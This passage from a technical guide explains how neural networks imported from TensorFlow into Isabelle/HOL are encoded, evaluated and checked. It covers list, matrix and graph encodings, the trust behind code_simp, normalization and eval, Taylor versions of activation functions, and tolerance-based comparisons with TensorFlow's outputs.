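- The layers of N are consistent for an input of the length of x.
- Every activation function in the table of N returns a list as long as the one it receives.

Under these assumptions,

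predict_list(N, x) = predict_matrix(M(N), x),

where M is the conversion from lists to matrices. The function on the right is a wrapper that turns x into a vector, runs the matrix version and turns the result back into a list. A second theorem makes the corresponding statement for a network that starts out as matrices.

The theorem covers only inputs of the right length. This is no real restriction for networks in the locale, because the theorems about when a result exists imply that both functions return `None` for any other length.

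The numbers may come from any commutative ring, a structure with addition, subtraction and multiplication in which the order of factors does not matter. Commutativity is needed because the list version multiplies input by weight and the matrix version multiplies weight by input. The real numbers form a commutative ring, but TensorFlow's 32-bit floating-point numbers do not. Adding the same floating-point products in a different order can change the rounding, so two implementations of the same layer may give slightly different results.

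A user who imports the same file twice, once as lists and once as matrices, cannot apply the theorem immediately. The theorem relates the list network N to its own conversion M(N), so the user must first prove that the separately imported matrix network equals M(N). The example theories for compass and the line classifier import each version separately and contain no proof that links them. It is simpler to import the network as lists and convert it inside the logic.

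No theorem of this kind connects the graph model to the layer model. In the library's abstract, Brucker and Stell say that they formalize networks in two ways and prove the two equivalent, and the introduction identifies these as the graph model and the layer model. But the equality theorems in the February 2026 version relate only lists and matrices, which are both variants of the layer model.

The library's theorems about graphs and layers concern the pattern of connections. Its templates extend a graph by a dense, activation or output layer. Brucker and Stell prove that the dense template connects every source neuron to every target neuron. For the other two templates, they prove that the edges pair sources and targets one to one. The dense template takes only n weights and a single bias for a layer of n units, whereas a trained layer with m inputs has m·n weights and n biases. The theorem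 therefore covers how a dense layer is connected but not what a trained one computes.

The library also defines a relation for comparing two layer functions f and g, presumably so that the order of the neurons would not matter. The definition requires permutations p and p′ such that, for every list x,

f(x) = p′(f(p(x))).

The second f should probably be g, which does not occur in this condition. As written, the condition is true for any f if p and p′ leave the order unchanged, so the relation holds between any two functions of the same type. This does not affect the equality theorem for lists and matrices, because the only lemma about the relation does not concern predictions.

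The graph version returns a result for an eight-pixel picture and the list version does not, so a general theorem about graph predictions would need to assume that every input has a value. For compass, the two encodings nearly agree on four test inputs. The imported graph's outputs are within 0.0001 of TensorFlow's, and the list network's are within 0.000001. But each output of compass depends on nine weights and a constant, and four examples are not enough to determine them.

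### Proof effort and when each encoding pays

The best evidence on proof effort comes from the line classifier, because Brucker and Stell prove nearly the same statements about it in both layer encodings. They first derive a closed form, an explicit formula that they prove equal to the network's output for every input. They then use it to prove four range lemmas. In each, the answer stays the same as long as every pixel stays within a given interval.

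The table compares the proofs. The last column is for the matrix version with the wrapper that takes and returns lists.

| Statement | Lists | Matrices | Matrices with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed form | `auto` | `auto`, `normalization`, then `simp` with facts about matrix dimensions | `auto`, `normalization`, then `simp` with facts about matrix dimensions |
| A result exists exactly for four pixels | `auto` | `auto` | `auto` |
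| Each of the four range lemmas | `simp` | `simp`, `normalization`, `argo` | `simp` |
| Exactly one output is 1, and the others are 0 | `simp`, `auto` | `simp`, unfolding of vector definitions, `simp`, `auto` | `simp`, `auto` |

`simp` is Isabelle's simplifier, which rewrites a statement using proved equations. `auto` combines `simp` with logical reasoning, `normalization` evaluates the statement by running it as a program, and `argo` is a solver for logic with linear arithmetic.

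With lists, the simplifier alone can prove a range lemma by inserting the closed form and settling the inequalities. With matrices, the claim is about vectors, which Isabelle must still evaluate after simplification before a solver can handle the arithmetic.

The wrapper removes this difference from the range lemmas because its inputs and outputs are lists again. The extra work is needed only once, in the proof of the closed form, so the wrapper is clearly better for proving many properties of a matrix network.

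The additional steps also affect what a user has to trust. The matrix proofs use normalization by evaluation, an oracle, for the closed form and again for each range lemma. With the wrapper, the range lemmas no longer call the oracle directly, but they still depend on the closed form, whose proof does. The list version proves the closed form and the range lemmas without the oracle.

For single inputs, the choice between lists and matrices hardly affects the proofs. Four lemmas establish that compass classifies its four pictures correctly, and each has a one-word proof in both encodings because Isabelle only has to run the network and compare numbers. The proofs may still take different amounts of time.

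This comparison rests on only one network, with 131 parameters, and the people who wrote the proofs also designed the encodings. The matrix proofs might be shorter with better simplification rules for vectors, or if someone with more experience of the matrix library wrote them. Still, their extra steps all deal with vectors and matrix dimensions, which the list encoding avoids, so the advantage of lists is probably not specific to this example.

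Matrices pay when a theorem concerns all networks of some kind. Compass is a simple case. With weights W₁ and W₂ and biases b₁ and b₂, one line of matrix algebra reduces its two identity layers to a single one:

(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂ = x(W₁W₂) + (b₁W₂ + b₂)

The same calculation works for any two layers of this kind, whatever their sizes. With lists, the proof would have to rearrange nested sums over the positions of the weights.

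The library's theorems on Lipschitz continuity are a more substantial example. A function is C-Lipschitz if the distance between two outputs is at most C times the distance between the inputs. Brucker and Stell prove that a dense layer is C·D-Lipschitz if its activation function is D-Lipschitz on the values it receives and the norm of the weight matrix is at most C. The norm here is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

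These theorems use vector and matrix types that include the dimensions in the type. The result for a single layer allows any number of inputs and units, but the prediction function for whole networks uses one size for all layers, so every weight matrix must be square. Compass has layers of 9, 3 and 4 units, so it does not fit without padding. A user who wants such a bound for an imported network has to do some of the work by hand.

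The digraph encoding is worth its drawbacks in fewer cases. Unlike a sequence of layers, it can represent connections that skip a layer, because an edge may lead from any vertex to any neuron with a higher number. But the importer reads only sequential networks, so a user would have to write a graph with such connections by hand. The graph also gives every neuron and edge its own name, which is useful for statements about individual weights, as in the comparison of the imported compass with its hand-written copy.

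For a trained classifier from TensorFlow, lists are therefore the sensible starting point. If a later proof needs linear algebra, the user can convert the network to matrices and use the equality theorem to transfer the result back to the list version. The digraph encoding has no such conversion or theorem, so a user who chooses it has to prove any result about predictions again for layers.

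## Choosing how to evaluate: rewriting, normalization or generated code

Once a network is in Isabelle, the user can prove many statements about it by running it. Isabelle has three methods for this, all of which use the same code equations. Simplifier rewriting (`code_simp`) builds a proof that the kernel checks step by step. Normalization by evaluation (`normalization`, or nbe) and generated-code execution (`eval`) run a compiled program instead, which is much faster but requires the user to trust more software.

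A single unit is enough to show how they differ. Take the unit with the weights 2, 4, 8 and 16 and the bias −5, which outputs 1 exactly when its weighted sum exceeds 5. For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, the claim is:

```
5 < wsum [2, 4, 8, 16] [1, 1, 0, 0]
```

Here `wsum` is a function for weighted sums with two code equations:

```
wsum [] [] = 0
wsum (w # ws) (x # xs) = w * x + wsum ws xs
```

The notation `w # ws` stands for a list whose first element is w and whose remaining elements are ws.

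### Rewriting with code_simp

`code_simp` doesn't translate anything. Isabelle's simplifier looks for a part of the claim that matches the left side of a code equation, replaces it with the right side, and repeats this until no equation applies:

```
5 < wsum [2, 4, 8, 16] [1, 1, 0, 0]
5 < 2 * 1 + wsum [4, 8, 16] [1, 0, 0]
5 < 2 * 1 + (4 * 1 + wsum [8, 16] [0, 0])
5 < 2 * 1 + (4 * 1 + (8 * 0 + (16 * 0 + 0)))
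5 < 6
True
```

The simplifier may take the steps in another order, and some of these lines combine several steps. For each step, the kernel creates a theorem that the old expression equals the new one. Chaining these theorems together proves that the claim equals True, and therefore proves the claim, without using an oracle. *Code generation from Isabelle/HOL theories* (Haftmann, Bulwahn and Nipkow, 2025), the manual for Isabelle's code generator, ranks this method as the most trustworthy.

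The claim may contain variables. If x replaces the second input, the simplifier computes what it can and leaves an inequality equivalent to 5 < 2 + 4x. Another method can then finish the proof from an assumption such as x ≥ 0.96.

Brucker and Stell use `code_simp` this way for a lemma about a polynomial in x. `code_simp` unfolds a sum of three terms, and the ordinary simplifier then puts the result in the desired form.

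Rewriting is slow because Isabelle represents a number as a term made of binary digits. Even one multiplication of two nine-digit numbers can take hundreds of rewriting steps, each with its own theorem.

### Normalization by evaluation

Normalization by evaluation hands the arithmetic to ML. Aehlig, Haftmann and Nipkow (2012), in *A compiled implementation of normalisation by evaluation*, describe the process, which comes down to five steps:

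1. Isabelle rewrites the claim and the code equations into a form that is better suited to execution. The kernel checks this step.
2. The code generator translates the equations into a program in a small intermediate language, and from there into ML functions.
3. The ML compiler compiles these functions and runs them on the translated claim.
4. Isabelle reads the resulting ML value back as a term and restores its types.
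5. Isabelle tidies up the term, again under the kernel's control, and chains the equations from all the steps into one.

In simplified form, the ML function for `wsum` looks like this:

```
fun wsum [Const ("Nil", []), Const ("Nil", [])] =
      Const ("0", [])
  | wsum [Const ("Cons", [xs, x]), Const ("Cons", [ws, w])] =
      plus [wsum [xs, ws], times [x, w]]
  | wsum [b, a] =
      Const ("wsum", [b, a])
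```

All values have the same ML type, whether they stand for numbers, lists or truth values. `Const` holds a named constant and its arguments, with the arguments in reverse order. `Nil` is the empty list and `Cons` is the function behind the symbol #. The type also has a constructor for variables, `Var`, and one for functions that have not yet received all their arguments.

The first two clauses correspond to the two code equations. The third allows computation with variables. If neither equation applies, the function returns its own name with its arguments, which leaves the expression unchanged. The functions for addition and multiplication also have such a clause.

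For the original claim, the program returns `Const ("True", [])`, which Isabelle reads back as True. With x as the second input, the product 4 · x matches no equation and stays in the result, which Isabelle reads back as roughly `5 < 2 + (4 * x + 0)`. The proof method `normalization` completes the proof if the result is True. Otherwise it leaves the simplified statement for another method, so the matrix proofs about the line classifier use the solver `argo` after it.

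The kernel does not check steps 2 to 4. The evaluator returns an equation between its input and its output, which Isabelle accepts through an oracle. Aehlig and colleagues describe this part of the system as an extension of Isabelle's trusted kernel. This part includes the translation, the ML compiler and the code that reads the result back.

*Normalization by Evaluation* (Aehlig and Nipkow, 2008), an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, gives some formal evidence that the method is sound. It proves in Isabelle that the result of a successful evaluation equals the input, but only for a mathematical model of the method, not for the ML code that implements it.

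The implementation also handles `if` in a way that the model does not cover. ML computes all arguments of a function before calling it, so if `if` were an ordinary function, a recursive function that used it would never stop. The implementation therefore translates `if` into ML's own case distinction. Aehlig and colleagues give only a short informal argument that this is correct. The binary step in the line classifier is an `if`, so normalization proofs about that network rely on this argument.

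### Generated-code execution

`eval` begins like normalization, with the same preprocessing and the same intermediate language. The code generator then prints an ordinary ML program, which uses ML's own lists:

```
fun wsum [] [] = zero
  | wsum (w :: ws) (x :: xs) = plus (times w x) (wsum ws xs);
```

The code generator also translates the claim into an ML expression that evaluates to true or false. The ML compiler compiles all the generated code, and Isabelle runs the expression.

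The program returns only a truth value, so Isabelle does not have to turn an ML value into a term. The oracle that accepts this value is called `holds_by_evaluation` in Isabelle's source code. If the value is true, the oracle creates the theorem that the claim is equivalent to a trivially true proposition. Otherwise, it creates only the theorem that the claim is equivalent to itself, and the proof attempt fails. A failed `eval` does not disprove the claim, so to prove that a weighted sum does not exceed 5, the user has to state that as the claim.

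Before compiling, `eval` rejects any claim that contains variables, because the native program has no value that could represent an unknown number. Putting "for all x" in front doesn't help, since a program can't try every real number.

The program generated for `eval` runs faster than the one for normalization because it doesn't wrap every value in a `Const` with a name. In benchmarks that Aehlig and colleagues ran with Isabelle 2011, normalization took 14 to 22 times as long as `eval`, and the simplifier took at least 45 times as long as normalization.

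Haftmann and Nipkow explain in *Code Generation via Higher-Order Rewrite Systems* why the results of generated code should be correct. The generated program consists of the same equations as the theorems it came from, so one could reproduce every step of its execution in the logic. If the program evaluates an expression t and terminates with a value v, the equation t = v follows from the code equations. They make no claim about programs that don't terminate.

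Translating type classes changes the equations considerably. Isabelle uses the symbol + for real numbers, integers and many other types, and its type classes determine which operation is meant. ML has no type classes, so the generated code passes a record of the right operations, called a dictionary, to each function that needs one. Haftmann and Nipkow prove on paper that this does not change the results of a program whose equations don't overlap, but Isabelle has not checked the proof.

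The table summarizes the differences:

| | `code_simp` | `normalization` | `eval` |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs | Isabelle's simplifier | ML functions on a single universal type | An ordinary ML program |
| Variables | Yes | Yes | No |
| What comes back | A theorem | A term, possibly with variables | True, or no result |
| Oracle | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted besides the kernel | Nothing | Translation, ML compiler, reading back | Translation, ML compiler, printing rules |

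### Finding the oracles behind a theorem

The command `thm_oracles`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every oracle that the theorem's proof depends on, directly or through other theorems. A proof with `eval` adds `holds_by_evaluation` to the list, one with `normalization` adds `normalization_by_evaluation`, and a skipped proof adds `skip_proof`.

Indirect dependencies on the oracle `holds_by_evaluation` are easy to miss. Brucker and Stell prove a lemma, `compass_img_defined`, that the compass network returns a result exactly when its input has nine entries. The proof is a single call of the ordinary simplifier, but it uses the fact that the imported network is well formed. The import proved that fact with `eval`, so the lemma also depends on the oracle.

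The proof of the line classifier's closed form in the list encoding uses only definitions, so it doesn't depend on an oracle.

`thm_oracles` shows that a proof used `eval`, but not which code-generator settings were in force at the time. For `eval`, those settings matter.

### Settings that could let a false statement through

Most settings of the code generator cannot make `eval` prove anything false. A new code equation must be a theorem, so a badly chosen one can make a program slow or keep it from terminating, but cannot make its results wrong. Michel (2012) posted a small example to an Isabelle mailing list. It defines the Fibonacci numbers in the usual way, proves `fib n = fib n` and declares this as the code equation for `fib`. The generated function then calls itself forever.

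A printing rule makes the generator write a particular piece of ML whenever it meets a particular Isabelle function. For instance, the library theory `Code_Target_Int` makes generated programs use ML's built-in integers instead of Isabelle's own, which is much faster, but Isabelle can't check that the two kinds of integer agree. Haftmann and colleagues advise users to avoid writing such rules themselves "at any cost", because it is easy to introduce a subtle error without noticing.

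Suppose a rule printed the relation < on integers as ML's `<=`. `eval` would then accept the claim that the weighted sum in the example exceeds 6, although the sum is exactly 6. The kernel can prove that 6 < 6 is false, and together the two results prove False, from which every other statement follows.

Developments that use `eval` for proofs should not load the theory `Code_Real_Approx_By_Float` from Isabelle's standard library, even though it looks ideal for neural networks. The theory is meant for generating programs, and it makes them use floating-point numbers for the reals, along with ML's exponential function. Its header contains a warning that the theory is inconsistent, and the file ends with a proof of False. It is a theorem that the cosine of π/2 is 0, but the floating-point program returns about 6 · 10⁻¹⁷, so `eval` also proves that the cosine of π/2 is not 0.

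`eval` uses the settings in force when the user calls it, so loading a theory for an unrelated purpose can change what later proofs rely on. Normalization avoids this risk because it compiles the intermediate program in its own way and ignores the printing rules.

### Real numbers as exact fractions

The weights of an imported network are real numbers, but no program can store an arbitrary real number. For execution, Isabelle restricts itself to those that come from fractions. It treats `Ratreal`, the function that turns a rational number into the corresponding real one, as the only way to build a real number. Proved equations then reduce real arithmetic to rational arithmetic, for example:

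```
Ratreal p + Ratreal q = Ratreal (p + q)
```

`Ratreal` can be used as the constructor for real numbers even though it can't represent √2 or π. Haftmann and colleagues explain that the choice of constructors for a type has to meet only syntactic conditions. The equations remain theorems about all the numbers they mention, but the program can't compute with numbers that `Ratreal` can't represent.

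A rational number is a pair of integers in lowest terms, with a positive denominator. The program calculates as people do by hand:

- a/c + b/d = (ad + bc) / (cd)
- a/c · b/d = (ab) / (cd)
- a/c < b/d exactly when ad < bc

After an addition or a multiplication, it divides the numerator and denominator by their greatest common divisor.

In the compass network, the first hidden unit has a weighted sum of 81938631/10⁸ for the northwest picture and a bias of 7082077/10⁹. Adding them over the product of their denominators gives 82,646,838,700,000,000/10¹⁷. Dividing the numerator and denominator by 10⁸ gives 826468387/10⁹, with no rounding error.

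The result is a statement about real numbers only because the arithmetic is exact. With exact arithmetic, the fractions can also grow from layer to layer, which affects running times.

### Why exp cannot run, and what the Taylor versions change

Isabelle defines the exponential function as the infinite series

exp x = 1 + x + x²/2! + x³/3! + …

`eval` can't compute sigmoid or softmax, because both use the exponential and no program can add up the infinitely many terms of its series. A different code equation would not help, because exp x is irrational for every rational x except 0. Normalization can only return an expression that still contains the exponential or its series, which is no use for comparing with a threshold.

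The same holds for the other activation functions defined using exp, such as tanh and softplus. ReLU, the binary step, softsign and hard_sigmoid need only fractions and comparisons, and run without difficulty.

Brucker and Stell therefore also define a version of exp that stops after the power n:

exptaylor n x = 1 + x + x²/2! + … + xⁿ/n!

For n = 2, this is 1 + x + x²/2. They then define Taylor versions of the activation functions by putting exptaylor in place of exp:

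- sigmoidtaylor n v = 1 / (1 + exptaylor n (−v))
- softmaxtaylor n divides exptaylor n v for each unit by the sum of these values over the layer.

Swish, elu, selu and a few other activation functions have similar versions. The user chooses n. All these versions use only addition, multiplication and division, so every evaluation method can run them on fractions.

A Taylor version is a different function, though, and a small n changes a network a great deal. The table compares sigmoid with its versions for n = 2 and n = 3:

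| v | sigmoid | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.286 | 0.273 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.381 | 48 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.167 | −0.214 |

Sigmoid rises steadily towards 1. The version for n = 2 reaches its maximum of 2/3 at v = 1 and then falls towards 0. A unit that should report a value above 0.7 never does so in this version. For n = 3, the denominator passes through 0 near v = 2.51, which explains the value 48. (At exactly 0 there would be no error either, because Isabelle defines division by zero to give 0.)

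Softmax can suffer in another way. If the compass network had a softmax output layer, the northwest picture would give these results:

| Direction | Value before softmax | softmax | softmaxtaylor, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 1.097 | 0.778 | 0.598 |
| Northeast | −1.374 | 0.066 | 0.126 |
| Southeast | −1.692 | 0.048 | 0.164 |
| Southwest | −0.879 | 0.108 | 0.112 |

The predicted class is still northwest, but the order of the other three is reversed. The polynomial 1 + v + v²/2 has its minimum at v = −1 and rises as v decreases further. If a network had only two classes, with the values −1 and −5, softmax would choose the first class, but this version would choose the second.

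An odd n is better for preserving the order because exptaylor n is then always increasing. Its derivative is exptaylor (n − 1), which is positive everywhere when n − 1 is even. However, for odd n the polynomial is negative when v is sufficiently negative, so some outputs of the layer may be negative. The layer then preserves the order only if the sum in the denominator is positive.

A theorem about the Taylor version does not automatically hold for the trained network. One remedy is to bound the difference between the two. If n is even, both exp(−v) and exptaylor n (−v) are positive, so the two versions of sigmoid differ by no more than these two numbers do. Taylor's theorem then gives the bound

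|sigmoid v − sigmoidtaylor n v| ≤ max(1, e⁻ᵛ) · |v|ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

For n = 10 and v between −1 and 1, the difference is at most 7 · 10⁻⁸, which is negligible for most purposes. But at v = 5, the n = 10 version gives 0.54, while sigmoid gives 0.993. The user must therefore also prove a bound on the values in the network.

One can also train the network in TensorFlow with the Taylor version as its activation function. The theorem is then about the same formula that was used in training, apart from rounding.

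If a user needs only the predicted class, it is often simpler to leave out the final softmax and compare its inputs, since softmax doesn't change which class is predicted. Those inputs are rational numbers if the earlier layers use executable functions.

Isabelle's `approximation` method can still prove inequalities with the original exp by enclosing the value of an expression between two bounds. For example, it can prove that sigmoid 1 is greater than 0.7, which is false for the Taylor version with n = 2. Brucker and Stell supply a wrapper, `forced_approximation`, that tries the precisions 15, 30, 60 and 120 in turn. They intend it mainly for debugging and experiments.

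### The import setting nn_proof_mode

The setting `nn_proof_mode` determines how the import proves that a new network meets the requirements of its encoding:

| Setting | What the import does | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| `skip` | Defines the network without generating proofs | None, but there are no theorems either |
| `sorry` | Accepts the theorems without proof | Yes, the one behind "sorry" |
| `eval` | Uses generated-code execution if possible | Yes |
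| `nbe` (default) | Uses normalization by evaluation if possible | Yes |
| `safe` | Uses `code_simp` | None |

After an import with `skip`, the user can run the network, but has no theorem that it is well formed. With `sorry`, the import adds this theorem without checking it, and later proofs can use it. This is convenient for a first draft with a large network, but the user should import the network again with one of the last three settings before relying on the results.

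In Brucker and Stell's examples, each import looks like this:

```
declare [[nn_proof_mode = eval]]
import_TensorFlow grid file "model.json" as seq_layer_list
declare [[nn_proof_mode = nbe]]
```

(The path to the file is shortened here.) The first line selects the fast method for the import and the last restores the default. According to the manual, `eval` is often much faster than the alternatives, but its safety depends on how the code generator is configured.

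Generated code makes sense for these proofs. That a network is well formed is a closed proposition about sizes and names, so the import doesn't need variables. The generated program mostly counts units and weights.

The setting applies only to the import. In the lemmas that follow, the user names a method directly. For example, in the list version of compass, `normalization` proves that the outputs agree with TensorFlow's, and `eval` proves that the network classifies its four pictures correctly. Restoring `nbe` after the import therefore makes the next import use normalization, but later proofs can still use `eval`.

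A user who wants no oracles must choose `safe` for the import and avoid `eval` and `normalization` in every later proof. The user can then confirm with `thm_oracles` that no oracles were used.

### Which method to use

For a statement without variables, `eval` is the sensible method while the work is in progress, when a quick answer matters most. If the statement contains variables, the choice is between `normalization` and `code_simp`, usually followed by a method that can handle inequalities.

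For the final version of a proof, the user should try `code_simp` first, because the resulting theorem depends only on the kernel. If `code_simp` is too slow, `normalization` is the next best choice because printing rules can't affect it. If `normalization` is also too slow, the user can use `eval`, but should then check which theories with printing rules are loaded.

The command `value` helps find mistakes. It evaluates an expression and prints the result without proving anything. By default it tries generated code first and falls back on normalization, but the user can choose a method, as in `value [nbe]` or `value [simp]`.

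A wrong choice usually shows itself in one of these ways:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| `eval` complains about a variable | The statement is not closed | Use `normalization` or `code_simp` |
| `eval` complains about a missing code equation | The statement contains something that no program can compute, such as exp | Use a Taylor version, or a method for inequalities |
| `eval` fails without an explanation | The statement is false, or a function met a case that its equations don't cover | Inspect the outputs with `value` |
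| `normalization` leaves an inequality with variables | The computation is finished, but the proof also needs the assumptions | Continue with `simp` or `argo` |
| `normalization` leaves a function such as `wsum` in the result | No equation fits, for example because two lists have different lengths | Check the sizes of the inputs |
| `code_simp` runs for a long time or exhausts the memory | The calculation is too large for rewriting | Use `normalization` or `eval` |
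| None of the methods stops | A code equation leads back to itself | List the equations with `code_thms` |

If the list of inputs to `wsum` is one number too short, the program for `eval` has no matching clause and raises an exception. Isabelle treats this as "no result", and the proof fails without showing where the mistake is. Given the same mistake, normalization leaves `wsum [16] []` in the statement, which shows that an input is missing.

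Normalization can also be slow because the ML compiler may take a long time to compile the functions it receives. Aehlig and colleagues report an unusual case in which generating and compiling the code took about 40 seconds for normalization and one second for `eval`.

A faulty printing rule produces no visible error, because `eval` still succeeds quickly. The best protection is to prove some of the same statements again with `normalization` or `code_simp`. If `eval` proves a statement that either of these methods reduces to `False`, a printing rule is the first thing to suspect.

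## Checking the imported network on particular inputs

Before proving more ambitious properties of an imported network, a user should check that the function in Isabelle behaves like the network in TensorFlow. To do this, they run the network on some inputs in TensorFlow, save the outputs, and prove in Isabelle that the imported function gives nearly the same numbers. They can also prove that the function assigns particular pictures to the right classes. None of these statements contains variables, so `eval` can prove them, and so can the slower methods.

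### Test data and approximate equality

For compass, the test data consists of two text files, one with inputs and one with the outputs that TensorFlow computed for them. Each file needs one `import_data_file` command. The one for the inputs is:

```
import_data_file "model/input.txt" defining input
```

The other file gets the name `predictions`. List positions in Isabelle start at 0, so `input!0` is the first input and `predictions!0` is the list of TensorFlow's four outputs for it.

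Brucker and Stell compare two numbers with a relation that allows a tolerance ε:

a ≈[ε]≈ b exactly when |a − b| ≤ ε

The tolerance is absolute, so with ε = 0.001 the outputs 0.0004 and 0.0012 count as equal, although one is three times the other. This hardly matters for compass, whose outputs are mostly around 1 or larger, but it would matter for a softmax layer with hundreds of classes.

A second relation extends this to whole results. Two lists agree if their entries agree pair by pair. Two missing results (`None` and `None`) also agree, but a list never agrees with a missing result. A companion function, `checkget_result_list`, returns both the computed outputs and the verdict, so a user who runs it with the command `value` can see how far off the outputs were when a comparison fails.

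The predicate for a whole test set takes a tolerance, a list of inputs, a prediction function P and a list of expected outputs. It pairs each input with the expected output at the same position, and is true if P(x) agrees with `Some y` for every pair (x, y). Since the expected result is always `Some y` for a list y, the predicate is false if the network returns `None` for any input.

The pairing stops at the end of the shorter list, as in the library's prediction functions. If the predictions file has only ten rows, the theorem covers only the first ten inputs, and if the file is empty, the theorem is true for any network. The same happens within a row, so a row with only three numbers leaves the fourth output of compass unchecked. A user can rule this out by also proving that the two files have the same number of rows and that each row has the right length. The example theories for the layer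 encodings don't include such lemmas.

### Agreement with TensorFlow

The library contains these comparisons with TensorFlow's outputs:

| Network | Encoding | Inputs | Tolerance | Proof method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass | Digraph | Four | 0.0001 | `normalization` |
| Compass | Lists | Four | 0.001 | `normalization` |
| Compass | Lists | Whole file | 0.000001 | `eval` |
| Compass | Matrices | Four | 0.001 | `eval` |
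| Compass | Matrices | Whole file | 0.000001 | `eval` |
| Line classifier | Lists | Whole file | 0.000001 | `simp` |
| Line classifier | Matrices with wrapper | Whole file | 0.000001 | `simp` |

For compass in the list encoding, the lemma about the whole file looks like this, with the notation slightly simplified:

```
lemma "0.000001 ⊨ {input} (predict NeuralNet) {predictions}"
  by eval
```

The lemma about four inputs still has some value, although it looks redundant because numbers that agree within 0.000001 also agree within 0.001. Its proof uses `normalization`, which does not use the printing rules that could make `eval` give a wrong result. The lemma also refers to `input!3` and `predictions!3`, so its proof would fail if either file had fewer than four rows.

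Together, the digraph and list results imply that these two encodings differ by at most 0.000101 on the first four inputs.

All these theorems are about numbers in a text file. Isabelle cannot check that TensorFlow produced those numbers, or that it used the same version of the model. If someone retrains the network and forgets to save new predictions, the proof will probably fail, which is a useful warning.

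### Why the comparison needs a tolerance

Brucker and Stell allow a difference because Isabelle calculates with exact real numbers and TensorFlow with 32-bit floating-point numbers. For example, the first hidden unit of compass has the exact value 0.826468387 in Isabelle for the northwest picture. TensorFlow cannot store this value exactly because it is not an integer times a power of two, as every float32 number is. The nearest float32 number is about 2 · 10⁻⁸ larger. TensorFlow also rounds after the individual additions and multiplications, and the importer's decimal weights add another small error.

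A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is strict for this network. For the northeast picture, the southwest output is about −8.219. Neighbouring float32 numbers of that size are about 9.5 · 10⁻⁷ apart, so the tolerance allows TensorFlow's answer to be off by only slightly more than one step. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, the comparison could fail even if the import were perfect.

The comparison is worthless if the tolerance is too large. Brucker and Stell use a tolerance of 0.15 in some exploratory commands for the digraph version. The northwest output is about 1.097 for the northwest picture and 1.133 for the northeast picture, so a check with that tolerance would accept either value in place of the other. The lemmas in the table use much smaller tolerances.

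A tolerance is harder to choose for deeper networks because rounding errors pass through more layers and large weights magnify them. A sensible approach is to start with a loose tolerance and tighten it until the proof fails. If the proof fails at a tolerance far above the expected rounding error, the import is worth checking.

### Class labels for the compass pictures

For a classifier, the user usually cares more about the predicted class than about the sixth decimal of an output. Brucker and Stell define the class as the position of the largest output:

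classify_as x n holds exactly when the network returns a result for x and its largest entry is at position n.

If several outputs tie for the largest, the definition takes the first. A broken network that returned 0 for every class would therefore classify the northwest picture correctly, as class 0, but misclassify the other three.

A third data file contains the four pictures. Four short lemmas spell out its contents, so that a reader can see which picture `compass!0` refers to. The claims about classes follow. For the northwest picture, the claim and its proof fit on one line:

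```
lemma classify_NW: "classify_as (compass!0) 0" by eval
```

The lemmas for northeast, southeast and southwest look the same, with 1, 2 or 3 in place of both zeros.

That class 0 means northwest is a convention. Isabelle knows only the numbers, and the person who writes the lemma supplies the intended answer.

A calculation with the imported weights gives these outputs:

| Picture | Northwest | Northeast | Southeast | Southwest | Lead of the largest |
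|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest | **1.097** | −1.374 | −1.692 | −0.879 | 1.976 |
| Northeast | 1.133 | **5.885** | 1.682 | −8.219 | 4.204 |
| Southeast | 0.843 | −1.489 | **3.479** | −2.215 | 2.636 |
| Southwest | 0.806 | −8.749 | 0.105 | **5.125** | 4.318 |

The northwest output barely changes with the arrow's direction and is largest for the northeast picture. The network classifies the northwest picture correctly mainly because the other three outputs are negative for that picture.

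The four lemmas are only about the network in Isabelle, but the leads show how close TensorFlow's outputs need to be to guarantee the same classes. If every output in Isabelle is within ε of TensorFlow's, rounding can lower the largest output by at most ε and raise any other by at most ε, so both programs give the same class whenever the lead is more than 2ε. The smallest lead here is 1.976, so agreement within 0.98 on these four pictures would guarantee the same classes in TensorFlow.

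### Which import errors the pictures would expose

The proofs that an imported network is well formed don't check its weights or the choice of activation function, so the tests have to check these. How well the tests do this depends on their inputs.

If the importer mistakenly gave the hidden layer of compass ReLU instead of the identity, the output for the northwest picture would not change, because all three hidden values are positive and ReLU leaves positive numbers alone. The northeast picture would reveal the mistake, because its first hidden value is about −2.295, which ReLU would replace with 0. The northeast output would fall from 5.885 to 0.379, below the northwest output of 1.228, and the network would misclassify the picture as northwest.

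Other mistakes would go unnoticed. These are the four pictures row by row:

| Picture | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 0 1 |
| Northeast | 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 |
| Southeast | 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| Southwest | 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |

The centre and the corners are black in all four pictures. If a bug swapped the weights of two corner pixels, every weighted sum, and therefore every output, would stay the same for these pictures. Only an input in which those two pixels differ could reveal the error.

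The four pictures give only three independent conditions on the ten numbers that define each output of compass. Adding the northwest and southeast pictures pixel by pixel gives the same result as adding the northeast and southwest ones. Each output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so its values for any three of the pictures determine its value for the fourth.

Two networks like compass, whose activation functions are all the identity, agree on all inputs if they agree exactly on the all-white picture and the nine pictures with a single black pixel. If they agree only within ε on these ten pictures, their outputs differ by at most 19ε for pixel values between 0 and 1, because the constant contributes at most ε and each of the nine weights at most 2ε. This bound assumes exact real arithmetic, so it does not include rounding errors inside TensorFlow. In general, no comparably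 short list of inputs works for networks with ReLU or step functions.

### Predictions and labels for the line classifier

The line classifier has two kinds of reference data. The predictions file contains TensorFlow's outputs, right or wrong, and the expectations files contain the correct labels.

For the predictions, Brucker and Stell use an interval version of the test-set predicate, equivalent to the original. It replaces each stored number p with the interval from p − 0.000001 to p + 0.000001 and requires the network's output to lie inside. In the list encoding, the ordinary simplifier proves the resulting theorem from the network's closed form, so unlike the compass comparisons, it doesn't depend on an oracle.

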